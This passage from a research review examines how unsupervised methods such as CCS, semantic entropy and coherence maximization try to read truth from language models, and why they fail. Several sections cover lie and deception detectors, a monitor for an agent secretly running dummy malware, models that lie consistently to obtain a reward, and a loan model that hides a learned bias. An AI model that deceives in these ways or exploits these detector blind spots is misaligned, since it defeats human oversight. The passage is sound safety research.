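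A CCS probe also finds the right answer through an XOR. To classify sentiment, it has to score "positive" high after a good review and "negative" high after a bad one. So researchers can't protect CCS by normalizing away all XORs. They would have to know which distracting feature to remove, and in a real dataset they may not know that there is one.

### Alice's opinions

Real datasets are unlikely to have the word "banana" inserted at random, but many contain opinions. In the second experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, it stated at random that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and it ended with "I think it is" and one of the two labels. On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. This time CCS did so fairly consistently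 across seeds. With T5-FLAN-XXL, stating her opinion once had too little effect, so Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat it five times.

They point out that the probe may not represent Alice's beliefs at all, since checking whether the two sentiment words in the text match would give the same results. The prompt also makes the right answer unclear. If everyone copies Alice, "I think it is" followed by her opinion is arguably the correct way to finish the text.

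The third experiment removed the stated opinion. The prompt gave worked examples in which Alice chose the right topic for each text, except that she deliberately chose the wrong one for texts about companies because she was an anti-capitalist. Half of the test items were about companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs followed Alice's rule, getting the company items wrong but doing well on the others. PCA and k-means mostly got the company items right, as did all the methods on T5-FLAN-XXL.

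No text in this experiment states Alice's answer to the final item, so matching words can't explain the result. But the probe classifies text that reads "Alice says", followed by one of the choices. Given the prompt, that sentence is true when it names the wrong choice. A CCS run that matched Alice's answers may therefore have been tracking whether the sentence was true, while the researchers scored it on whether the choice was true of the company. I take this as better evidence that a dataset can leave open which truth is meant than that CCS ignores truth.

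In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the prompt and added nothing for the methods to discover. They gave Chinchilla questions from TruthfulQA with a plain prompt, with an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths, and with the same instruction addressed to a Professor Smith. The methods' accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and better with either instruction, especially for PCA and k-means. The pattern was weaker in the other two models. The researchers argue that a method that detected knowledge wouldn't be sensitive to such details. This seems too strong, since a model may do more to evaluate an answer when the prompt asks for care. Still, they would not have known which prompt to prefer without labels.

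Finally, they measured how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer. If two methods are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions. In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than unrelated errors would explain. Some of that agreement could come from questions the model itself gets wrong, and Schouten and Bloem later found places in the text where the two methods differ. Still, the agreement suggests that problems with one unsupervised method are likely to affect others. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that none of the newer methods reliably did well on more realistic tests.

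### Whose knowledge?

CCS checks only one logical rule, and a better method might check many. Farquhar and colleagues expect that checking more rules would eliminate distractions like the random words but not simulated speakers. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and those beliefs can also be logically consistent. For example, a careful flat-earther who accepts that the earth is flat also rejects the claim that it is round and any conjunction that includes that claim. In a 2024 talk on the work, Varma suggested looking beyond consistency, for some difference between how a model represents truth and how it represents other features.

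Burns (2022) had already discussed this problem in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits* and was more hopeful. He agreed that a future model would probably represent "what a human would say" alongside its own beliefs, and that CCS might find the wrong one. But he expected the model to represent only a few such truth-like features consistently. Representing whether a statement is true, or whether people think it is, often helps a model predict text, but representing whether Bill Gates thinks so seldom does unless the prompt mentions him.

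Researchers could then look for these features one at a time, requiring each new one to have a low loss and little correlation with those already found. Burns imagined that one to three bits of information would then be enough to identify the model's own belief among two to eight candidates. He thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, probably wouldn't be very different.

Burns also proposed ways to choose between these features without labels. On questions too hard for any human, the "what a human would say" feature should be near 50%, while the model's own belief should be confident. A feature for what a misaligned AI would say is harder to distinguish from the model's belief. Burns suggested that a simulated liar has to keep track of when it is lying, so its lies should be easier to predict from its own representations than from those behind the model's honest belief.

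The theorems don't refute this argument, because they count the patterns that a probe could output, while Burns was counting the features that a model actually represents. Farquhar and colleagues disagree with him and expect that number to be large. Marks thought that features such as "true according to Alice" might be manageable, but that a list that included arbitrary combinations of features would not be. His commenters mostly expected the combinations to be less salient, which would make the list more manageable. Roger's 20 successive probes are some evidence that the list is long.

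I find the test with hard questions less convincing than the claim about numbers. The test would rule out a simulated speaker who admits ignorance, but not a simulated crank who is sure of everything or a simulated expert who knows as much as the model.

A more radical objection is that a model trained only to predict text has no knowledge separate from that of the speakers it simulates. Burns himself guessed that the models of 2022 might represent only what a human would say is true. If so, the experiments on Chinchilla couldn't have shown CCS missing the model's own view, because the model didn't have one. The usual reply is that predicting text often requires tracking facts that a character gets wrong. Suppose a man leaves his umbrella in the hall, and his wife takes it while he is upstairs. To predict what he finds when he comes down, the model has to represent that the umbrella is gone,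 even though he believes it is there. The model therefore has a use for representing something like reality, although in this example it is still only reality according to the narrator.

Chat models are a better test, because their developers train them to answer as one particular assistant. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from history, including Darwin, and scored statements with a truth probe fitted with labels. Prompting the model to play a character changed what it said but had little effect on its representation of truth. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised the scores of falsehoods that the characters would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light, by only about 0.05. They reached 0.43 on a scale from 0 for a typical falsehood to 1 for a typical truth. Some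 other kinds of training moved the scores further.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, made the task harder by placing true and false answers under the same prompt, which told the model to be, say, a staunch flat-earther. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of earlier truth and deception probes ranged from 0.33 to 0.90. Many of these probes tracked other features that had gone along with truth in their training data, such as whether an answer followed instructions. The researchers then trained a probe on labeled facts that included cases where the prompt demanded the wrong answer, and it reached 0.976.

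So in these chat models, something like the assistant's own view can still be read while the model plays someone else. This supports Burns's expectation that such a feature would exist. But both teams needed labels to find it, and several of the earlier probes missed it even though their developers used labels or explicit instructions to be honest or dishonest. A method that uses only consistency has less information.

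### Coherence and belief

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argued in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that lie detectors of this kind face practical and philosophical obstacles. They fitted CCS to LLaMA 30B, an early open model, using simple statements paired with their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the statements of each kind were true. The table gives the results for three layers.

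| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average score, plain statements | Average score, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

The losses are very low, but the accuracy is close to guessing. In the first two rows the probe had learned to detect the word "not", and in the third it had found another, equally useless feature. Subtracting the averages should have hidden the negation, but it removes only what a linear probe can read, and these probes had a hidden layer of 100 units that could pick up other traces. The result is therefore less damaging to the linear version of CCS, but it does show that training can find the sort of probe that the theorems describe.

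Labels didn't solve the problem either. Probes trained on labeled statements about other topics were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37–41% accurate on negated versions, which is worse than guessing. When the training data also included the plain versions and some negated statements about companies, accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%.

Levinstein and Herrmann then argued that no check for coherence can isolate truth. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$, the laws of probability give

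$$\Pr(x\wedge P(x))+\Pr(\neg x\vee\neg P(x))=1.$$

If $P$ means "commonly believed", the first term is the probability that the statement is true and commonly believed, and the second is the probability that it is false or not commonly believed. The two add up to 1, as the probabilities of truth and falsehood do.

The equation is correct, but it requires a rather contrived probe that looks for one property in plain statements and a different one in their negations. A probe that looked for "true and commonly believed" in both would give low scores to both an obscure fact and its negation, and CCS would penalize it. The other example, "believed by most people", is a more serious rival to truth. If most people accept a statement, most people reject its negation, so this feature passes the consistency check on any question with a clear majority view, with no need for a contrived probe. It also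 gives the same answers as truth wherever most people are right, so a test set of well-known facts wouldn't distinguish the two.

Even a probe that always found the truth might not be reading the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann compare it to someone who predicts stock prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate, but the uncle doesn't believe them, as his own investments would show. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt the philosopher Harding's account of representation, in which a pattern of activations represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it to do its task, and it can be wrong. CCS tests none of these conditions. Its scores also don't measure how sure a model is, because the confidence term rewards moving a pair from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 regardless of the model's actual uncertainty.

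This matters more for honesty than for correctness. A developer who only wants correct answers can use the uncle's advice in reverse, but a lie detector has to compare a model's statements with its own beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether language models have beliefs as an empirical question that better probes could help settle, since tracking the truth may well help a model predict text.

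### Consistency as a reward

Suppose a developer trains a model to give consistent and confident answers, using the negative of the CCS loss as the reward. The model can earn the maximum reward by reporting what its own information supports, by reporting what most people believe, by consistently playing a flat-earther, or by saying "Yes" whenever a question mentions an animal. The reward doesn't favor any of these policies over the others, just as Christiano and colleagues' two reporters earned the same loss in training. Which policy the model learns depends on where it starts, which policies are easiest to reach, and what else the developer rewards.

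Consistency alone doesn't determine the answers to the four questions in the first table. A model can accept or reject each of the eight texts, which allows 256 combinations, and consistency eliminates all but 16. Choosing the right one takes another four bits, one for each question, which is as much information as the answer key contains. Burns argues that a fixed model may represent only a few of the consistent patterns, in which case fewer bits would be enough. Training weakens this argument, since it can create features that the original model didn't have. A simple, consistent rule may also be easier to learn than honest answers to hard questions.

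## How do label-free methods fare on realistic data?

A label-free method can fail on a dataset in which half the film reviews end in "Banana", but no developer would use such data in practice. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan and colleagues looked for failures on more ordinary material: math solutions, political claims, news comments and computer commands. They did not change the models' weights, so all of these failures occurred before any optimization pressure.

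The tests measured whether each method gave the right answers, and no model had a reason to lie, so the results bear on honesty only indirectly. But a score that tracks political leaning instead of the facts is also a poor guide to whether a model believes what it says.

### Why earlier benchmarks flattered the methods

The usual benchmarks make the task easier than it would be in practice, because truth is the most salient feature, right and wrong answers are about equally common, and every question has a definite answer. Burns and colleagues, for example, used only balanced datasets and questions with well-defined answers.

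In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 models a few examples of a task with randomly assigned labels. Although the labels carried no information about which answers were right, the examples closed 53–93% of the performance gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labeled ones. The examples probably helped by showing the model what the task was. A method can therefore score well on these benchmarks without being good at finding the truth.

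### What the researchers tested

Canavan and colleagues used versions of Llama 3.1 trained only to predict text, and had them judge statements without first writing out any reasoning. They tested CCS and PCA, which use the model's activations, and bootstrapped prompting, which uses its outputs. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels some examples unaided, then labels others with those labeled examples in its prompt, and the process repeats. This method often does about as well as internal coherence maximization and uses far less compute.

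Another method, easy-to-hard generalization, uses labels, but only on an easy task. The researchers fitted a probe to labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the hard task. Adding more easy datasets made little difference in early trials. As an upper bound for comparison, they used probes and prompts with correct labels for the hard task.

The researchers still used labels with the label-free probes, both to decide which end of the probes' scale meant "true" and to choose the layer. They read activations from the layer where CCS did best on unmodified math problems.

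### Distractions that stand out

The math problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For each problem, the 8-billion-parameter model was given one correct and one incorrect solution and judged whether the first was more correct. The researchers then added distractions. In one version, the prompt included the phrase "a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. In other versions, they changed the punctuation of one solution, for example by adding exclamation points, or rewrote it in the past or future tense.

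The professor's opinion cut most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the punctuation changed, and within 2 points when the tense changed. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion was more salient to the model than the other changes. That is plausible, but they didn't measure salience separately from the drop in accuracy.

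In ordinary text, a professor's answer is also good evidence. It makes sense for a small model to rely on it when the model can't solve the problem without writing out the steps, and no single prompt shows that this professor is right only half the time. The methods' mistake is therefore understandable, but it still makes them less useful for finding out what the model can work out on its own.

The LIAR dataset contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with one label for accuracy and an uncorrelated one for political leaning. With a prompt about leaning, every method predicted leaning. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of principal components still predicted leaning better than accuracy. This may be partly because judging accuracy can require details that a small model never learned, such as a budget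 figure, while the leaning is often obvious from the wording.

A similar pattern appeared in comments from a news site. On the question of whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. So the method that avoided the distraction on one dataset failed on the other, and a developer without labels wouldn't know which method to choose.

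### When nearly everything is safe

A developer who wants to catch an AI agent running malware will have many records of harmless behavior but few or no records of attacks. To imitate this, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands. GPT-4o mini was trying to complete an assigned task in every sequence, and in the malicious ones it was also trying to download and run a dummy malware file. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of each training set.

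The label-free methods did poorly even with balanced training data, where CCS on the 8-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of about 0.75. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used the training set exceeded 0.75 on either model. The probe fitted only to number comparisons doesn't use that training set, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but just 0.67 on the smaller one.

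These figures may somewhat overstate how well the methods work. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but no commands in the malicious ones, so a method could improve its score by recognizing that model's style.

A method with an AUROC of 0.75 would also be hard to use. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sequences are malicious, and the scores of safe and malicious sequences follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 50 of the malicious sequences would flag about 1,700 safe ones. With an AUROC of 0.87, it would flag about 550 safe ones.

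The results on math solutions were more surprising. When every solution in the training set was wrong, CCS and PCA did at least as well as with balanced data, even though subtracting the mean should have removed the truth signal, just as it would if the right answer were always "Yes". When every training solution was correct, they did much worse, as expected.

Canavan and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps wrong solutions vary in how wrong they look to the model. Suppose an absurd solution is at −1 along the truth direction and one with a subtle slip is at −0.2. Subtracting their average of −0.6 puts them at −0.4 and 0.4, so there is still variation for a probe to find. That average is wrong for the correct solutions in the test set, but this doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Correct solutions may look more alike, which would leave less variation.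 If so, a malware monitor has the worse kind of imbalance, since nearly all of its training data are safe.

A developer could use the model's unaided guesses to pick a more balanced training set. Canavan and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't test it, and they point out that salient distractions could bias those guesses too.

### Confidence where there is no answer

Some questions have no correct answer, and others are too hard for the model. A good truth score should be near the middle of its range for both. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing math solutions with normative political claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. They compared how widely the scores varied in each group. With $G$ for the math scores, $P$ for the political scores and $\mu$ for the averages, their measure is

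$$\frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}.$$

If correct solutions score 1, incorrect ones −1 and all political claims 0, the measure is 1. If half of the political claims score 1 and the other half −1, the measure is 0.5.

Every label-free and easy-to-hard method was below 0.6, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on math. If the two groups have the same average score, a value of 0.6 means the standard deviation of the political scores is about 82% of the standard deviation of the math scores. The methods' confidence was about the same on politics as on arithmetic.

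The label-free methods went wrong in different ways. CCS mostly separated the math from the politics. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the math solutions well but marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. A lie detector that relied on those scores might flag a model for stating a conservative opinion. The probe trained with labels for this task did well, but the researchers had specified which claims were normative. They acknowledge that real datasets would rarely mix such different kinds of text.

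### Removing the distraction

An earlier remedy, from *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024), tries to remove distractions before fitting the probe. It first averages the activations of the two texts in each contrast pair. If both texts end in "Banana", the average still reflects that word, but the difference between true and false should largely cancel out because one text is true and the other false. The method then groups similar averages and does the usual subtraction separately within each group.

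This removes the average effect of "positive" in reviews that end in "Banana", and separately in those that end in "Shed". Ordinary subtraction over the whole dataset leaves the difference between the two effects in place, and CCS can learn that difference instead of truth. Laurito and colleagues used Mistral 7B to repeat the experiments with random words and Alice's opinion. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

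| Method | Random words, usual subtraction | Random words, by group | Alice's opinion, usual subtraction | Alice's opinion, by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 77 | 56 | 77 |
| Top principal component | 51 | 81 | 68 | 69 |
| Probe fitted with labels | 94 | – | 85 | – |

Cluster normalization helped a great deal with random words, but with Alice's opinion it helped only CCS. It also didn't reduce the effect of the prompt. On a set of common claims, CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% accurate when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. With cluster normalization, the figures were 65% and 76%. Laurito and colleagues say that their method doesn't distinguish what a model knows from what a character it simulates would know.

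Cluster normalization did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA when Canavan and colleagues tried it on the math problems with the professor's opinion. One possible reason is that the professor gives a different number for each problem, so the prompts may not form one group where he supports the first solution and another where he supports the second. The reviews are easy to group because Alice's opinion is always one of two words.

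### Combining predictors and adding easy labels

Truth may be among the hundred or so most salient features even when it isn't the most salient one. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions or successive principal components. In one version, they added the probes one by one, counting a probe positively if it agreed with the combination so far on more than half of the examples, and negatively otherwise. This stops the probes from canceling each other out, but it doesn't guarantee that the majority tracks truth.

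In another version, they weighted each probe according to its AUROC on the labeled number comparisons, so that a probe at 0.9 counted about 55 times as much as one at 0.5. They also fitted single probes to minimize the CCS loss on the hard task plus a supervised loss on the easy one. They hoped the unlabeled data would help find features relevant to the hard task and the easy labels would help rule out those unrelated to truth.

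These remedies helped only in some cases. Ensembles of principal components were the only methods that avoided political leaning on LIAR, but they didn't avoid toxicity in the news comments. On the mixture of math and politics, the ensemble of principal components weighted by easy labels was worse at ranking the math solutions. On mostly safe command sequences, using unlabeled data from the task did more harm than good. No combination exceeded 0.75, while easy labels alone reached 0.87 on the larger model.

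Easy labels can also introduce distractions. von Klinski and colleagues trained two probes on simple labeled facts about cities and translations, then tested them on questions such as "What is 7+6?" that required the answer in square brackets. The correct answer was in parentheses and a wrong one was in square brackets. The AUROCs were 0.07 and 0.105, so the probes nearly always ranked the wrong answer above the right one, apparently because it followed the instruction.

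Their own probe, trained partly on prompts that demanded wrong answers, scored a perfect 1 on this test. None of these probes is label-free, but the result matters for any method that relies on easy labels. The easy data must include cases where the truth and the distraction conflict, and the developer must know what the distraction is to construct them.

### Failing silently

Canavan and colleagues could detect all these failures because they had the right answers. Someone using a label-free method to catch AIs breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice wouldn't have those answers. The method would produce scores whether or not they meant anything, and its user might not discover the problem until a disaster happened.

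Shrivastava and colleagues saw a small example of this when they tried to reproduce internal coherence maximization. On pairs of chatbot responses, the method's label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labeled all 256 examples. Without the correct labels, a user wouldn't have known to stop at the peak.

Comparing several methods may not expose the problem. Nearly all of them followed political leaning on LIAR, so their agreement could have been mistaken for confirmation. Developers can test a method on data with known answers and similar difficulties, as Canavan and colleagues recommend, but this covers only the difficulties someone has anticipated. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a probe that reads a model's activations while the model answers "Did you lie?". On Gemma 4 31B, the probe passed three tests for known distractions almost perfectly, but its AUROC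 was only 0.171 on true and false answers when prompts told the model to play someone with false beliefs.

Even building a test set for deception is difficult. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or strategically deceptive. Labeling an output strategically deceptive requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, whereas people can check a math solution without knowing either.

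Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that summarizes loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities and penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavored countries more critically. It may have been planning to hide its bias, or it may just have acquired a habit of describing some applicants harshly. Researchers can't say whether a deception detector should flag the summaries until they know which explanation is right. Smith and colleagues suggest varying the situation to see whether the model's behavior changes with what it believes, but they expect this to take careful work for each case.

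## Why do agreement and coherence track truth at all?

Despite these failures, label-free methods often do far better than chance on ordinary questions, even though nothing in them refers to truth. The main reason is that developers first train language models to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it accurate. Agreement among a model's answers and coherence among its judgments reflect probabilities it learned from that text. They can therefore track truth only as well as those probabilities do.

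### Entropy over meanings

One way to measure agreement is to ask a model the same question several times. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might answer "KRAS G12C", which is right, and then "KRAS G12D", only because sampling involves chance. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls such arbitrary errors confabulations. It detects them with semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning.

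The method samples ten answers and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers go in one group if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together. Another language model makes these comparisons. In the simplest version, if $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy in bits is

$$SE=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c.$$

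If the ten answers split 9 to 1, this gives

$$0.9\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.9}+0.1\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.1}\approx0.14+0.33=0.47.$$

If they split 4, 3 and 3, it gives

$$0.4\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.4}+2\times0.3\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.3}\approx0.53+1.04=1.57.$$

The model is more likely to be wrong when its answers differ in meaning. When answers are grouped by meaning, ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of zero. Without the grouping, ten different phrasings of one answer would have an entropy of 3.32 bits, the same as ten answers with different meanings.

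Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, scored 0.691, and a classifier trained on the models' activations with labels scored 0.687. The models were older ones such as Llama 2, but the result varied little with model size. Some of the method's mistakes came from how it grouped answers by meaning. When a model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted these as different answers and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

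Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy misses errors a model makes consistently. All ten answers may agree because the model has learned a common misconception, makes the same reasoning mistake each time, or is lying to obtain a reward. The last case matters most for honesty, since a model that lies consistently gets the same score as one that reports what it knows.

### Why a split vote is a warning

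Semantic entropy works only if models are less unanimous when they are wrong. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses calibration to explain why this should be true of base models, which are trained only to predict text. A model is calibrated in the paper's sense if, among the questions where its most common answer makes up 70% of its samples, that answer is right about 70% of the time.

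Suppose a model gives its top answer a 70% probability on a set of questions but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability to 60% on all such questions would reduce its average prediction loss by about 0.03 bits per question. Training on text minimizes this loss, so it should correct any miscalibration that is easy to correct. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume, with some theoretical support, that training finds the easy adjustments.

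The adjustment is easy only if the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first word. A model can plausibly do this for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a math problem that takes a page of working. The theory therefore predicts calibration for base models that answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration when a model reasons at length, or after reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring outputs instead of accurate predictions.

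In over 650 experiments with 50 samples per question, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with under a billion parameters. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, calibration stayed fairly good after fine-tuning on example answers, which still trains the model to predict text, but became much worse after further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier work tested instruction-tuned models only in the chat format, so the format might cause some of the overconfidence.

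Written reasoning affected base models differently. On grade-school math problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples gave it. Majority voting still worked well, although that share understated the chance that the answer was right.

### Unanimous errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that semantic entropy misses. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36–0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied between samples. The low scores follow almost automatically from the definition, because errors chosen for being unanimous have an entropy near zero, and no correct answer can have an entropy below that.

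More worryingly, they also found that as models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Probes trained with labels were also worse at detecting self-consistent errors, scoring 0.75–0.86 compared with 0.86–0.96 on varying errors, even though these probes don't depend on agreement between samples.

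The sampling method probably made unanimity more common. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which favors likely words. With just two possible one-word answers, this setting squares their probabilities and rescales them, so an answer with a probability of 80% rises to 94%. The chance that 15 samples all give that answer rises from 3.5% to 40%. The models were also instruction-tuned. A calibrated base model sampled at the normal temperature should be right on nearly all the questions where its samples are unanimous.

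Different models rarely share these errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. A second model can therefore provide information that more samples from the first cannot.

### A search for labels that fit together

Semantic entropy considers one question at a time. Internal coherence maximization, the method of Wen and colleagues, labels many statements together, so that the labels of some can help correct those of others. It uses a score with two parts. Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label when its prompt contains all the other labeled statements. A penalty then counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to a math problem as correct. For a set $D$ of statements $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

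$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\;D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D),$$

where $I$ is the number of contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

Trying every possible labeling would take far too long, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. It gives eight statements random labels and resolves any contradictions.
2. It picks a statement, favoring unlabeled ones that are logically related to those already labeled, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
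3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and chooses the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by $d$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search continues.
5. It returns to step 2, and can revise labels it assigned earlier.

The fourth step lets the search accept some bad changes early on, so it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels. Starting from eight wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately in a test on Llama 8B.

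Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposite statements. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether hacking unit tests or writing correct code is more harmless. There are 16 ways to label the four statements as true or false, and four of them avoid contradictions. Of those four, mutual predictability favors the two that treat honesty and correct code alike, either both as more harmless or both as less harmless. Internal coherence maximization chooses between these two using what the model has learned about the word "harmless". It can do this because its labels are words whose meaning the model has already learned, whereas CCS can't make this choice.

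The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of CCS probes and of Llama models trained on different sets of labels. Crowdworkers provided the human labels.

| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS | Internal coherence maximization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking math solutions | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 63.0 | 90.9 |
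| Choosing the better chatbot reply | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 | 68.0 |
| Guessing an author's gender | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | – | 79.7 |

The last task is closest to the situation these methods are meant for, because people are poor at it. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time, while the label-free method scored within a point of training on correct labels. All four tasks measure correctness or people's preferences, not whether a model says what it believes.

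Part of the improvement probably comes from showing the model what the task is, as Shrivastava and colleagues' randomly labeled examples did. But the particular labels matter too. When Wen and colleagues replaced the original labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were placed at random, the models did substantially worse. They suspect that the original labels, including the wrong ones, better fit the model's own concept of the task.

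The penalty for contradictions mattered much more on the chatbot replies than on TruthfulQA. Without it, the search almost always ended up giving every comparison of replies the same label, which makes each label easy to predict from the others.

The method can't elicit a concept that isn't salient to the model. Wen and colleagues invented a judge who prefers poems that mention the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. The search predicted the judge's choices no better than chance, even though the rule is simple and labels that followed it would be easy to predict from one another. Nothing in the prompt pointed to the rule, and the model already had other criteria for judging poems.

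The method also struggled on test sets of difficult chats and math, where most of the reward models scored close to chance, whether they were trained on coherent labels or human ones. The exception was a Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels, which reached 66%. Here the human labels provided information that the label-free method had failed to draw out of the model.

### Coherence as compression

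Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, propose a theory of why such methods work. They define a deterministic policy as a choice of one answer to every question in a set. Its coherence is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all those answers together. This can be computed one answer at a time, with each prediction based on the answers before it:

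$$\chi(\pi)=\sum_{n}\log_2 P(a_n\mid a_1,\dots,a_{n-1}).$$

If the model gives the first answer a probability of 1/2 and then the second a probability of 1/4, the coherence is −1 − 2 = −3. An ideal code would need 3 bits to store these two answers. The most coherent policy is therefore the one whose answers compress best. Answers that follow a rule familiar to the model take few bits, because the first few answers make the rest predictable.

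Internal coherence maximization uses a similar quantity, but predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. The formula gives the same result regardless of the order of the answers only if the model updates its predictions as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would, which real models do only approximately.

Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling to find coherent policies. They repeatedly pick a question and draw a new answer to it given the current answers to all the others. Debate between two copies of a model fits this scheme if each copy keeps rewriting its argument in response to the other's, though this version of debate has no judge. A simple form of bootstrapped prompting approximates Gibbs sampling.

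Their main theorem concerns a learner who has $N$ correct labels and chooses the policy with the best accuracy on them, minus a penalty for the number of bits it takes to describe the policy. The description length depends on a prior $P$, a probability distribution over policies. For any other distribution $Q$ over policies and a small enough $\delta$, the learner's accuracy is, with probability $1-\delta$, at least

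$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{accuracy}]-\sqrt{\frac{2L}{N}}-\Big(H(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big)\sqrt{\frac{2+o(1)}{NL}}.$$

Here $L$ stands for $\log_2(1/\delta)$, $H$ is entropy, KL measures how far $P$ is from $Q$, and $o(1)$ vanishes as $\delta$ shrinks. (The published theorem gives $H(Q)$ the opposite sign, but its proof leads to the version above.) Only the KL term depends on the prior, so if $Q$ is the distribution that the correct answers come from, the bound is highest when the prior is as close to $Q$ as possible. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest available approximation to $Q$, and that measuring coherence with one therefore gives the best guarantee.

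The theorem requires $L$ to be much larger than the description length, so it covers only extremely unlikely worst cases. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that maximizing a lower bound doesn't make a method the most accurate in practice, and they did not compare their method with other ways of penalizing complexity.

They have a related bound that works for ordinary values of $\delta$. If the correct answers take $B$ bits to describe, accuracy is at least

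$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2\,(2B+\log_2 e)+2L}{N}}.$$

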